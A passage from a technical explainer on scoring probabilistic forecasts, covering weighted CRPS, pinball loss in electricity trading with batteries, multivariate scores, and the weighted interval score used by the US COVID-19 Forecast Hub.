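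This happens because extreme outcomes are partly bad luck, which nobody could have forecast. Among cases where the outcome was 2, the correct forecasts are centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. If almost all the variance were predictable, the correct forecaster would win on the extreme cases too. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because the forecaster then does best by reporting the true probability density multiplied by the same weight and rescaled. If only losses above £10 million count, the best strategy is to forecast a loss above £10 million every day.

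Selecting cases by the forecast does not have this effect. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a supermarket example. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so as a group these products always look over-forecast, even when the forecasts are perfect. Grouping products by predicted sales and comparing each group's average forecast with its average sales avoids this problem. A bank can likewise take the days when its VaR was highest and check whether about 1% were exceptions.

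To emphasise extremes in a score, the analyst can fix the weights in advance and attach them to possible values instead of to days. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) at each value z, for example 1 above a loss of £10 million and 0 below. Calm days count too. If the day's loss y is below £10 million, the integral adds up (1 − F(z))² over the values above £10 million, so any probability the forecaster gave to those larger losses worsens the score. With all the weight above the threshold for the top 5%, the correct forecaster in the simulation scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. An analyst can also put the weights on quantile levels, and the pinball loss at level 0.99 is the special case with all the weight on one level.

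Weighting the tail does not make a small sample more informative. With the same weights, a forecaster who ignores the predictable part of the variance scores 0.019, barely worse than the correct forecaster. Under the ordinary CRPS, their scores are 0.57 and 0.46, respectively. In further experiments, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with a heavier-tailed alternative. When the weights covered only the far tail, tests using an unweighted logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests using the weighted scores.

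## Electricity trading with a battery: whether a lower quantile loss earns more

Bank supervisors test one quantile, whereas energy forecasters usually score 99 and average the losses, a practice they adopted with the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014). Hong, Pinson and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic energy forecasting*, count 581 participants from 61 countries in its four tracks, which covered electricity demand, electricity prices, wind power and solar power. Contestants submitted quantiles at levels from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and the organisers averaged the pinball loss over all of them (*Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, 2024).

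The competition worked like a rolling backtest. According to Hong (2017) in *GEFCom2014 load forecasting data*, the demand track had 15 rounds. Contestants started with 69 months of hourly demand and 117 months of temperatures, forecast every hour of the next month, and received more data before each new round. Forecasts in the price track reached 24 hours ahead. Only the last twelve rounds of that track counted, and later rounds had more weight, according to *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023). A wind power contest that Browell and colleagues (2020) describe in *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* also used the pinball loss, but its final score averaged each contestant's best five rounds out of six.

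### The pinball loss as a bill

Suppose an electricity retailer orders power for one hour of tomorrow at £60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If its customers use more than it ordered, it buys the rest at £90, which is £30 per MWh more than it would have paid with perfect foresight. If they use less, it sells the surplus at £50 and loses £10 per MWh. For an order x and a demand y:

extra cost = 30 × (y − x) when demand is above the order

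extra cost = 10 × (x − y) when demand is below it

This cost is 40 times the pinball loss at level 0.75, since 0.75 × 40 = 30 and 0.25 × 40 = 10. The order with the lowest expected cost is therefore the 0.75 quantile of demand. For other prices, the right level is the unit cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the unit costs of a shortage and a surplus.

If demand is normally distributed with a median of 80 MWh and a standard deviation of 15.6 MWh, the 0.75 quantile is 90.5 MWh, and ordering that much has an expected extra cost of £198. Ordering the median of the same forecast distribution has an expected extra cost of £249, which is 26% more. The calculation assumes the retailer knows the two unit costs in advance. In practice, shortages tend to be most expensive when the whole market is short, so the right quantile level changes from hour to hour.

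A company whose shortages cost 99 times as much as its surpluses needs the 0.99 quantile, and one with equal costs needs the median. The average pinball loss over 99 levels is therefore proportional to the average bill of 99 imaginary companies, one for each level, whose two unit costs always add up to the same amount. The retailer is only the company at level 0.75, so it should use the model with the lowest loss at that level, even if another model has a lower average loss. Gneiting (2012), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warns that comparisons can be grossly misleading unless the score matches the forecasting task.

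### Murphy diagrams

Two companies that need the same quantile can still disagree about which forecast of it is better. Ehm and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, developed a chart that shows when this happens, the Murphy diagram. It is easiest to understand if one treats the retailer's order as a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each MWh. For the unit at position θ there are two possible mistakes:

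- buying a unit that nobody needs (the order is above θ and demand is not) costs 1 − q;
- not buying a unit that customers do need (demand is above θ and the order is not) costs q.

Adding these costs over all units gives the pinball loss. Other proper scores for the same quantile, such as the pinball loss on a logarithmic scale, add up the same costs with different weights. A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average cost at each θ as a curve. If one curve is never above the other, its forecast is at least as good under every one of these scores. If the curves cross, which forecast scores better depends on the weights.

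Suppose demand is 80 on one day and 120 on the next. Forecaster A's 0.75 quantiles are 85 and 100, and forecaster B's are 90 and 110. B's total pinball loss is 10, against 16.25 for A, but neither forecaster is better at every demand threshold. Only B makes a mistake at thresholds between 85 and 90, and only A does at thresholds between 100 and 110. A power station operator who only has to decide whether to keep a reserve unit ready for demand above 87 would have done better with A, because B's forecast of 90 on the first day calls for a reserve that isn't needed.

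Each such diagram covers one quantile level. To cover all cost ratios between 0 and 1 at once, an analyst can fix an event, such as demand above 90 MWh, and compare the forecast probabilities of that event for decision-makers with each ratio. In a short test, the curves may cross by chance, particularly at values of θ that demand rarely reaches.

### A battery on the German market

A battery owner who trades electricity has a more complicated decision than the retailer. In the day-ahead auction, traders submit orders around noon for each hour of the next day. The owner must choose an hour to charge, an hour to discharge and the prices to accept, or stay out of the market. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022) noted in *Forecasting Electricity Prices* that the field had no standard procedure for measuring the economic value of forecasts.

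Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, tested which statistical score a battery owner could use to choose the most profitable forecasts. They used German day-ahead prices from 2015 to 2023 and nine forecasting models. All nine started from the same point forecast, which came from a regression on recent prices, expected demand and the day of the week, refitted on a rolling 364-day window. Each model then used the point forecast's errors over the last 182 days to turn it into 99 quantiles. The simplest model, historical simulation, adds the quantiles of those errors to the point forecast. Others make the intervals symmetrical, fit a flexible distribution to the errors, or use versions of quantile regression.

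Every day, each score picked the model with the best results over the previous 30 days, and the battery traded on that model's forecasts. Serafin and Uniejewski compared six scores:

- the pinball loss averaged over all hours and levels;
- the pinball loss of the quantile used for buying, of the one used for selling, and of the two together;
- the coverage of the prediction interval over all 24 hours;
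- "coverage in the traded hours", the share of days on which the buying price was below its upper quantile and the selling price above its lower one.

The trading rule comes from *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (Uniejewski, 2023). The battery's owner picks the hours with the lowest and highest median price forecasts. With an 80% interval, the owner offers to buy at up to the 0.9 quantile in the cheap hour and to sell at no less than the 0.1 quantile in the expensive one. Suppose these limits are €55 and €80 per MWh, and the market prices are €50 and €90. Both orders go through at the market prices. The battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging, so the profit is 0.9 × 90 − 50/0.9, or about €25. If only one order goes through, the battery ends the day full or empty, and the owner has to correct this the next day with an extra order at whatever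 the market price is.

Choosing models by coverage in the traded hours gave the highest profit per MWh at almost every interval width from 50% to 98%. Among the pinball scores, the average over all hours and levels did best, ahead of those that focused on the quantiles used for trading. Serafin and Uniejewski graph the profits without a significance test, so it is unclear how much of the differences is due to chance.

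### Why filling more orders can pay

The winning score counts the days on which both orders would have gone through, so it measures only coverage and does not penalize width. The result is therefore weak evidence that well-calibrated forecasts earn more. It could equally mean that generous limits earn more under this trading rule.

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, show how the rule can reward forecasts that are too wide. They simplify the rule so that either both orders go through or neither does. The expected profit is then the chance that both go through times the average profit when they do. Wider forecasts raise that chance but lower the average profit, because they let in less profitable trades.

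In one of their settings, the average price is €50 in the cheap hour and €100 in the expensive one, and the two prices are independent, each with a standard deviation of €10. If the battery loses no energy, the true 80% interval gives an 81% chance of trading and an expected profit of €43.7 per MWh. Doubling the standard deviation in the forecast raises these to 99% and €49.8. The true quantiles earn less because they block trades that would nearly always have been profitable. A higher buying limit doesn't change what the battery pays on days when a lower one would also have been accepted, since everyone in the auction pays the market price. When the two prices are closer together and more volatile, wider forecasts can reduce profits, because some of the extra trades lose money.

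Whether more accurate models earn more also depends on how profit is measured. When Hirsch and Ziel applied the rule to real German prices, their most accurate models had the highest total profits, but with narrow intervals some less accurate models earned more per MWh traded. Serafin and Uniejewski used profit per MWh because the models traded different amounts.

### Other markets and other trading rules

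Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, used a rule without limit prices. Their battery owner forecasts the distribution of profit for each pair of hours, picks the pair with the highest median, and stays out of the market if the chance of a loss reaches a threshold. They tested the rule on German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. The table shows four of their methods in Germany, with a trading cost of €40 per MWh. The last column gives profit as a share of the €66,055 that the owner of a 1 MWh battery would have earned over the three years by knowing all prices in advance.

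| Method | Coverage of hourly 95% intervals | CRPS of hourly prices | CRPS of battery profit | Share of best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 93.6% | 16.2 | 16.1 | 81.0% |
| Repeated random splits | 94.3% | 16.4 | 14.3 | 85.5% |
| Historical simulation | 94.4% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 81.4% |
| In-sample errors | 92.6% | 18.7 | 15.7 | 83.8% |

The first three methods average forecasts from several training windows. Quantile regression had the best hourly CRPS and the lowest profit of the four. The method based on in-sample errors had the worst hourly CRPS and the worst coverage, but the second-highest profit. An owner choosing between these two by hourly CRPS or coverage would have picked the less profitable one.

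In Germany, a simple point forecast that skipped days with an expected loss earned 83.0%, which was 2.5 percentage points less than the best probabilistic method. The difference in Spain was 5.5 points. Weron and Maciejowska chose the threshold for each probabilistic method by its profit over the test period itself, which overstates these gains. In Germany, though, repeated random splits earned the most at every threshold except the lowest. Without trading costs, the probabilistic methods gained almost nothing over the point forecast, because trading was profitable on nearly every day and few days were worth skipping.

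More accurate point forecasts also don't always earn more. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) found no apparent correlation between gains in accuracy and gains in trading results in data from the European exchange EPEX, though the correlation was more visible in the Iberian and New England markets.

Hirsch and Ziel compared seven models on five years of German prices, using the forecasts to optimise a battery owner's trades directly. When the owner maximised expected profit, the models with the best statistical scores also earned the most. When the owner instead tried to avoid bad outcomes, a model with a CRPS of 13.5 often earned more than the best-scoring models, whose CRPS was 10.8. But that model understated the risk, so its higher profit came with risks the owner was trying to avoid. Returns fell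 below the model's value at risk up to 23 percentage points more often than forecast.

A battery's profit is a poor test of a whole forecast. If the battery charges in one hour and discharges in another, the forecast only has to identify the day's cheapest and most expensive hours. It can be badly wrong about the other 22 and still produce the maximum profit. The same forecast may perform terribly if the owner buys a battery that takes four hours to charge.

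The best evidence that more accurate forecasts earn more comes from selling wind and solar power. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a live contest in which teams forecast the output of British wind and solar farms every day for three months and decided how much of it to sell a day ahead. Nobody could have trained on the test data, because it did not exist yet. Among the better teams, a pinball loss 1 MWh lower was associated with £0.18 million more revenue (95% interval £0.11 million to £0.25 million). The best teams had losses of 22 to 25 MWh and revenues of about £88 million, so a 4% lower loss corresponded to roughly 0.2% more revenue.

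That estimate leaves out one outlier, a team that ranked sixth in forecasting but thirteenth in revenue. Another team ranked twelfth in forecasting and seventh in revenue. One team submitted a single absurd value for one quantile, which raised its average pinball loss to 2.6 billion MWh but did not affect its revenue of £87.5 million.

Part of the reason for the mismatch is that the contest's market did not have the fixed shortage and surplus costs of the retailer's. For production y and a sale of x, the revenue in each half-hour was

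revenue = x × D + (y − x) × (S − 0.07 × (y − x))

where D is the day-ahead price and S is the price at which the market settles the difference between production and sales. The best sale is y − (S − D)/0.14, and the revenue lost by selling another amount is 0.07 times the squared distance from it. If S is £14 above D, the team should hold back 100 MWh. Since the loss is a squared error, the best sale in advance depends on the mean of production and of the price difference, while the contest scored nine quantiles of production alone. Selling exactly what the farms went on to produce would have earned £92.0 million, only about £3 million more than the winner did. Perfect decisions, which also exploit the price difference, would have earned £105.2 million. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) describes training a power forecast on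 lost revenue instead of accuracy, which raised revenue in its case studies.

### What hourly losses cannot detect

Weron and Maciejowska's quantile regression did well on hourly prices but badly on profit because it forecast each hour separately. To get a distribution of profit, they had to assume that the hours were independent. But a cold, windless day raises both morning and evening prices, and the battery earns the difference between them.

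Suppose two forecasts both give a price of €40 or €80 at 4 a.m. and €90 or €130 at 8 p.m., each with probability one half. In the first forecast, the prices move together, so they are either €40 and €90 or €80 and €130. In the second, they are independent, so all four combinations are equally likely. Both forecasts have the same quantiles for each hour, so they get the same pinball losses whatever the actual prices are.

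With a trading cost of €30 and no energy losses, the first forecast implies a certain profit of €20. The second implies profits of €60, €20, €20 and −€20 with equal probability, which means a 25% chance of a loss. An owner who stays out of the market when the chance of a loss is 20% or more would trade on the first forecast but not on the second. If the hours do move together, this owner forgoes €20 a day by using the second forecast. An owner who always trades loses nothing by using it, because the expected price difference is €50 under both forecasts.

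More generally, if the two prices have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, then

variance of the price difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

If the prices in two hours each have a standard deviation of €20, their difference has a standard deviation of €28.3 when the prices are independent and €12.6 when their correlation is 0.8. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore makes profit look riskier than it is. In Weron and Maciejowska's German results, quantile regression's 95% intervals were slightly too narrow for hourly prices, covering 93.6% of them, but too wide for profits, covering 97.3%.

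### The energy score and the variogram score

Scoring the hours jointly requires a forecast in the form of scenarios, each with a price for all 24 hours. The energy score extends the CRPS to such forecasts:

energy score = average distance from the outcome to a scenario − ½ × average distance between two scenarios

The distance is normally the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences across the hours. With a single hour, the formula gives the CRPS. The variogram score is based on the absolute price difference between each pair of hours, raised to a power p that is usually 0.5 or 1. For each pair, it squares the gap between the actual value of this quantity and its average over the scenarios, then adds up the squared gaps.

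The table applies both scores to the two forecasts above, assuming that the hours really do move together.

| Score (lower is better) | Hours move together | Hours independent |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of each hour | 10 | 10 |
| Energy score, straight-line distance | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Energy score, sum of absolute differences | 20 | 20 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 0 | 0 |

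The energy score can detect dependence between hours only with some distances. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the score splits into a separate CRPS for each hour and cannot detect dependence. Weron and Maciejowska used this distance, which is why their energy scores are almost the same as their hourly CRPS.

Even with the straight-line distance, the energy score often changes little when the dependence is wrong. Hirsch and Ziel gave one model's hourly forecasts different dependence structures while keeping each hour's distribution the same. Replacing independence with correlations estimated from past data left the CRPS at 10.77 and lowered the energy score by 3.5%, from 65.0 to 62.7. The variogram score with p = 0.5 fell by 21%. A small change in a score can still be easy to detect if the score varies little from day to day, so these percentages alone do not show which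 score makes the better test.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so a wrong forecast can score as well as the true one. With p = 1 it gives the two forecasts in the table the same score, because the average price difference is €50 in both. Adding €100 to every hour of a forecast doesn't change its score either, because the differences stay the same. For a battery owner, the score's worst weakness is that it uses absolute differences. If prices will be €50 at 4 a.m. and €100 at 8 p.m., a forecast of €100 at 4 a.m. and €50 at 8 p.m. gets a perfect variogram score, but would lead the owner to charge in the evening, when power is most expensive. The hourly CRPS would penalise that forecast by €50 in each hour, so an analyst who uses the variogram score should also report the CRPS.

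## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: scoring intervals across states and over time

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, whereas the battery trading studies tested models on past prices. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Hub in April 2020. Every week, teams from universities, companies and government agencies submitted forecasts for the states and the whole country. Each forecast of deaths gave 23 quantiles for the number reported in each of the next four weeks, at levels 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99.

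*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub produced two of them, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline was a naive forecast whose spread came from earlier week-to-week changes. The ensemble combined the teams' forecasts one quantile level at a time, at first by averaging them and from late July 2020 by taking their median, which is less affected by a single extreme forecast. If five teams put the 0.9 quantile at 90, 100, 110, 120 and 5,000 deaths, the average is 1,084 but the median is 110.

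### The weighted interval score

The 23 quantiles consist of the median and the ends of 11 central prediction intervals. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome y with probability α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y is inside the interval. For the 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each death by which y falls outside it adds 20 to the score.

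The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines all the intervals with the median m. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the version that the Hub uses, which gives each interval a weight of α/2:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

where K is the number of intervals. Suppose a team forecasts a state's deaths next week with only five quantiles: 60, 85, 100, 120 and 160, at levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. The state then reports 140 deaths.

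| | Weighted width | Weighted miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | – | ½ × 40 = 20 | 20 |
| 50% interval, 85 to 120 | 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 | 0.25 × 4 × 20 = 20 | 28.75 |
| 90% interval, 60 to 160 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 13.75 | 40 | 53.75 |
| Sum divided by 2.5 | 5.5 | 16 | 21.5 |

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so missing any interval by 20 deaths adds 20 to the sum. The weights also make the width of a 90% interval count much less than the width of a 50% interval.

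The WIS is always twice the average pinball loss, because the pinball losses at the two ends of an interval add up to α/2 times its interval score. In the example, the pinball losses at the five levels are 4, 13.75, 20, 15 and 1, which average 10.75. The WIS therefore approximates the CRPS, with an accuracy that depends on the levels. For the calibrated normal forecast with an expected CRPS of 0.564, the Hub's 23 levels give an expected WIS of 0.503, and the seven levels it required for case forecasts give 0.429.

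Analysts like the WIS partly because it splits into spread, underprediction and overprediction. The score of 21.5 consists of 5.5 for spread and 16 for underprediction. If the state had reported exactly 100 deaths, the score would have been 5.5, all for spread. Bracher and colleagues used the split to compare two influenza models with similar spreads. Their average WIS values were 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points, and the difference came from the penalties for underprediction and overprediction.

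Even a perfectly calibrated forecast incurs penalties for misses. If it is normal and uses the Hub's 23 quantile levels, about 42% of its expected WIS comes from spread and 29% from misses in each direction. An imbalance between the two directions is better evidence of poor calibration. Cramer and colleagues found that the models of COVID-19 deaths generally had larger penalties for underprediction than for overprediction.

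### Near misses and the logarithmic score

The CDC's earlier influenza contests used the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. The score ignores the probability assigned to every other value, however close, and it cannot be calculated from quantiles alone. Contestants had to assign a probability to each of a fixed set of ranges, and in a new epidemic it was hard to know which ranges to use.

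Bracher and colleagues show how the two scores can disagree, using two forecasts that were both far below the outcome of 190. The WIS values below come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced two wrong figures in the original article.

| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.95 quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 |
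| WIS (lower is better) | 105.3 | 88.9 |

F does better on the logarithmic score because it gave the outcome a probability of about 1 in 12,000, against 1 in 16,000 for G. G does better on the WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues say G was arguably more useful if the outcome is the number of hospital beds needed. A hospital that prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have had 128 beds with G and 118 with F.

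They also object that a single forecast can ruin a team's record under the logarithmic score, which is minus infinity if the forecast assigned the outcome zero probability. The influenza contest avoided this by setting a floor of −10, but the floor made the score improper. An earlier attempt to credit near misses by adding up the probabilities of neighbouring ranges also made the score improper.

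Bracher and colleagues accept that the harsher logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences. The WIS gives the same score to a forecast that gave 190 a very small probability and one that ruled it out, as long as their 23 quantiles are the same. But in this example, F gets the better logarithmic score because of a difference between two tiny probabilities, and few planners would act on that difference. For decisions about beds or staff, the WIS is the more sensible choice.

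The choice between WIS and the logarithmic score can affect rankings, but mostly among models of similar quality. Yuan, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, ranked seven models on forecasts of weekly influenza in Hong Kong. The same models came first and last under both scores, but the model that came second by WIS was fourth by the logarithmic score.

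### Comparing teams that skip weeks

Many teams missed weeks or covered only some states. Cramer and colleagues included a model if it had complete forecasts for at least 25 of 51 locations in at least 60% of the weeks. Two included models could have been scored on quite different locations and weeks, so their plain average scores are not comparable.

The Hub's remedy is to compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both made.

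1. For models i and j, find the combinations of state, week and horizon that both forecast. Divide the average WIS of i on these by the average WIS of j. Call the ratio r(i, j).
2. Take the geometric mean of model i's ratios with all M models, including its ratio of 1 with itself: [r(i, 1) × r(i, 2) × … × r(i, M)]^(1/M).
3. Divide the result by the baseline's result from the same calculation.

The final number, the relative WIS, is 1 for the baseline, and lower values are better. If every team submits every forecast, the procedure gives the same result as dividing each model's average WIS by the baseline's.

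The procedure treats a model's missing forecasts as if they would have compared with its rivals' forecasts in the same way as the ones it submitted. Suppose half of all weeks are calm and half are surges. Teams A and B run identical models, which do well in calm weeks and badly in surges, but B submits nothing during surges.

| | WIS in calm weeks | WIS in surges | Average over weeks submitted | Relative WIS |
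|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.00 |
| Team A | 6 | 120 | 63 | 0.92 |
| Team B | 6 | none | 6 | 0.74 |

A plain average would make B look ten times as good as A, and the pairwise method removes most of that advantage. But B still scores better than A, even though both use the same model, because B's comparison with the baseline covers only calm weeks. Team A also appears to beat the baseline, although its average WIS is 15% higher than the baseline's. The comparison with B worsens the baseline's result because it leaves out the surges, when the baseline did relatively well.

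*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the Hub's case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. The best model by most measures, LNQ-ens1, submitted forecasts for about two-thirds of that period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. It may have been the best model, since its coverage was close to 95% even when cases were rising. But nobody knows how it would have performed during the Delta or Omicron waves, and coverage, unlike the relative WIS, is not adjusted for missed weeks.

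Other organisers handle gaps differently. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a British forecasting tournament in which anyone who missed a week received the median score of those who took part. A forecaster who expected to do worse than the median in a difficult week would therefore gain by skipping it. The UK Health Security Agency also had gaps, because it introduced some of its own models late or dropped them for a while. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) filled these gaps by rerunning every model for the whole season, as they report in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. This is the cleanest solution, but it requires access to every model, which the organisers of an open hub don't have.

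### Large states, epidemic peaks and the logarithmic scale

The WIS is in the units of the outcome, so an average over many places and weeks mostly reflects large places and epidemic peaks. In 2024–25, the ensemble from FluSight, the CDC's influenza hub, had an average WIS of 2,828 for national hospital admissions and 75 for individual states and territories (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). If the national series were averaged with those of the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, it would supply about 42% of the total.

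Cramer and colleagues left national forecasts out of their averages for this reason. They also left out the territories, because weekly deaths there were often zero or close to it, and these easy forecasts would have lowered the average of any team that made them.

Even among the states, those with more expected deaths have more influence on the total score. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) note in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that a correct, roughly normal forecast has an expected CRPS of about 0.56 times its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20% of expected deaths everywhere, a state with 1,000 expected deaths has an expected CRPS of 113, and a state with 10 has 1.13. Improving the large state's score by 1% therefore lowers the total as much as forecasting the small state perfectly.

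Bosse and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of every quantile and of the outcome before calculating the WIS. The score then depends on ratios, so a point forecast of 100 when 200 people die scores ln 2, or 0.69, and so does a forecast of 10 when 20 die. The two states above would both have an expected score of about 0.11. The transformation has to come before the scoring, because the logarithm of the WIS is not a proper score.

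The logarithmic scale also suits the way epidemics grow. Suppose weekly cases double from 1,000 to 2,000, when one forecaster expected no change and another expected 4,000. Their errors in the growth rate are equally large, and both are wrong by 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, although on the natural scale the first is wrong by 1,000 cases and the second by 2,000.

Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the natural and logarithmic scales. The ranking of models for a single forecast mostly stayed the same, but averages over many forecasts changed considerably. Forecasts were penalized most heavily on the natural scale when they missed a peak and kept rising while cases fell, and on the logarithmic scale when they missed the start of a wave while numbers were still low. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

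Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. The choice of added number affects how much weight each country gets in the average. With 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest countries had the most influence, and with a very large number the results resembled those on the natural scale.

Bracher and colleagues consider the dominance of large places and peaks an advantage, because it directs attention to where public health is most affected. Someone who allocates hospital beds should agree, but someone who has to warn of a new wave needs the logarithmic scale or a score for the direction of change. Kennedy and colleagues scored England's influenza forecasts on both the number of admissions, using the WIS per head of population, and the direction of change. They compared the agency's ensemble with combinations of three models rerun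 after the season. On average, the national ensemble was 47% better at forecasting the number of admissions, but the agency's influenza ensembles were 22% worse at forecasting whether admissions would rise, fall or stay stable.

### Deaths, cases and the decision to stop publishing

The ensemble was the best of the 28 models of COVID-19 deaths. Its relative WIS of 0.61 means its WIS was 39% lower than the baseline's. Cramer and colleagues report the following results for the 50 states, where the relative point error compares each model's mean absolute error with the baseline's.

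| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative point error | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Hub baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 11% | 34% | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 2.74 | 3.17 |

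Coverage alone would have been a poor guide, because the baseline's coverage was nearly as good as the ensemble's, and the last model in the table had almost the same coverage as the baseline but three times its WIS. Covid19Sim-Simulator had better point forecasts than the baseline, but lost that advantage because its intervals were far too narrow.

The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts. It succeeded by avoiding bad forecasts, and was rarely the best for a given state and week. It still tended to forecast too few deaths when a wave was rising and too many when the wave was falling.

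Case forecasts were much worse. Lopez and colleagues reported that only seven models had a lower relative WIS than the baseline at state level, and 11 did at national level. No model's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories, even one week ahead.

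Coverage fell sharply again in later surges, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, published as the Omicron variant spread, the ensemble's WIS was the highest ever, and reported cases were outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will lose some coverage in rising waves, because the analyst selects those weeks by their outcomes. But this can't explain the low coverage over the whole period. The baseline, which always forecast no change, beat most teams in rising and falling phases only because its intervals were wider.

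Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people usually test positive some time before they die, so reported cases were an early indicator of deaths. No standard surveillance data provided a similar indicator for cases. Case forecasts, which could have given the earliest warning of a wave, were therefore the least reliable.

### Data that change after the forecast

Health departments correct their figures for weeks or months, so every forecast involves at least two versions of the data, the one the team had at the forecast origin and the one the analyst treats as the truth. Suppose a state first reports 80 deaths for last week and later corrects this to 100. The baseline's median for next week was 80 in real time, but it is 100 in a backtest on the corrected data, which makes the baseline look better than it could have been.

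Neither a strict split by date nor Hassanat and Altarawneh's automated test would detect this leak, because the corrected figure is for a week before the origin. The solution is to archive each version of the data, give the model only the version available at each origin, and score all forecasts against one later version.

Cramer and colleagues scored death forecasts against the data as they stood on 16 November 2021, and ignored figures first published in the previous two weeks because they might still change. They also dropped 11 observations with negative weekly deaths, which arose when states removed deaths from their cumulative totals. When some states added a large backlog of deaths to a single week, the baseline carried the inflated number forward, which made other models look better by comparison. But leaving out individual outliers and revised figures hardly changed the rankings.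 Lopez and colleagues found revisions in 17% of the weekly case counts they checked, and excluding those weeks made essentially no difference to their results.

A later version of the data is not always closer to what the teams tried to forecast. In August 2022 Johns Hopkins University, which supplied the data for several hubs, changed its British series from deaths within 28 days of a positive test to deaths with COVID-19 on the death certificate. It revised all past figures to match, and the new ones were higher on average. A team that had forecast the original series perfectly in 2021 would therefore appear to have predicted too few deaths. Bosse and colleagues used the original 2021 data in their study of the British tournament for this reason. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* repeated its evaluation with data from a second source, and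 its overall results held.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The FluSight ensemble has continued to beat the baseline. Frutos and colleagues report that its average WIS for states and territories was 27% lower than the baseline's in 2022–23, 26% lower in 2023–24 and 40% lower in 2024–25. Its 95% intervals covered 81%, 92% and 91% of outcomes in those three seasons.

They also tested whether it helps to give more weight to models that have done well recently. They calculated the weights from the data available at each forecast date, without later revisions, and scored the results against data from July 2025. At least one of six weighting methods beat the unweighted median every season, but not always the same one. A median weighted by performance over the last six weeks did better than the unweighted median in the first two seasons and slightly worse in the third. Choosing the best of six methods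 afterwards also exaggerates the benefit, so the unweighted median remains a reasonable default.

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) also found, using European COVID-19 forecasts from 2021 and 2022, that selecting the best recent models did not substantially improve on using all of them. Adding models helped, mostly when the ensemble grew from two to four.

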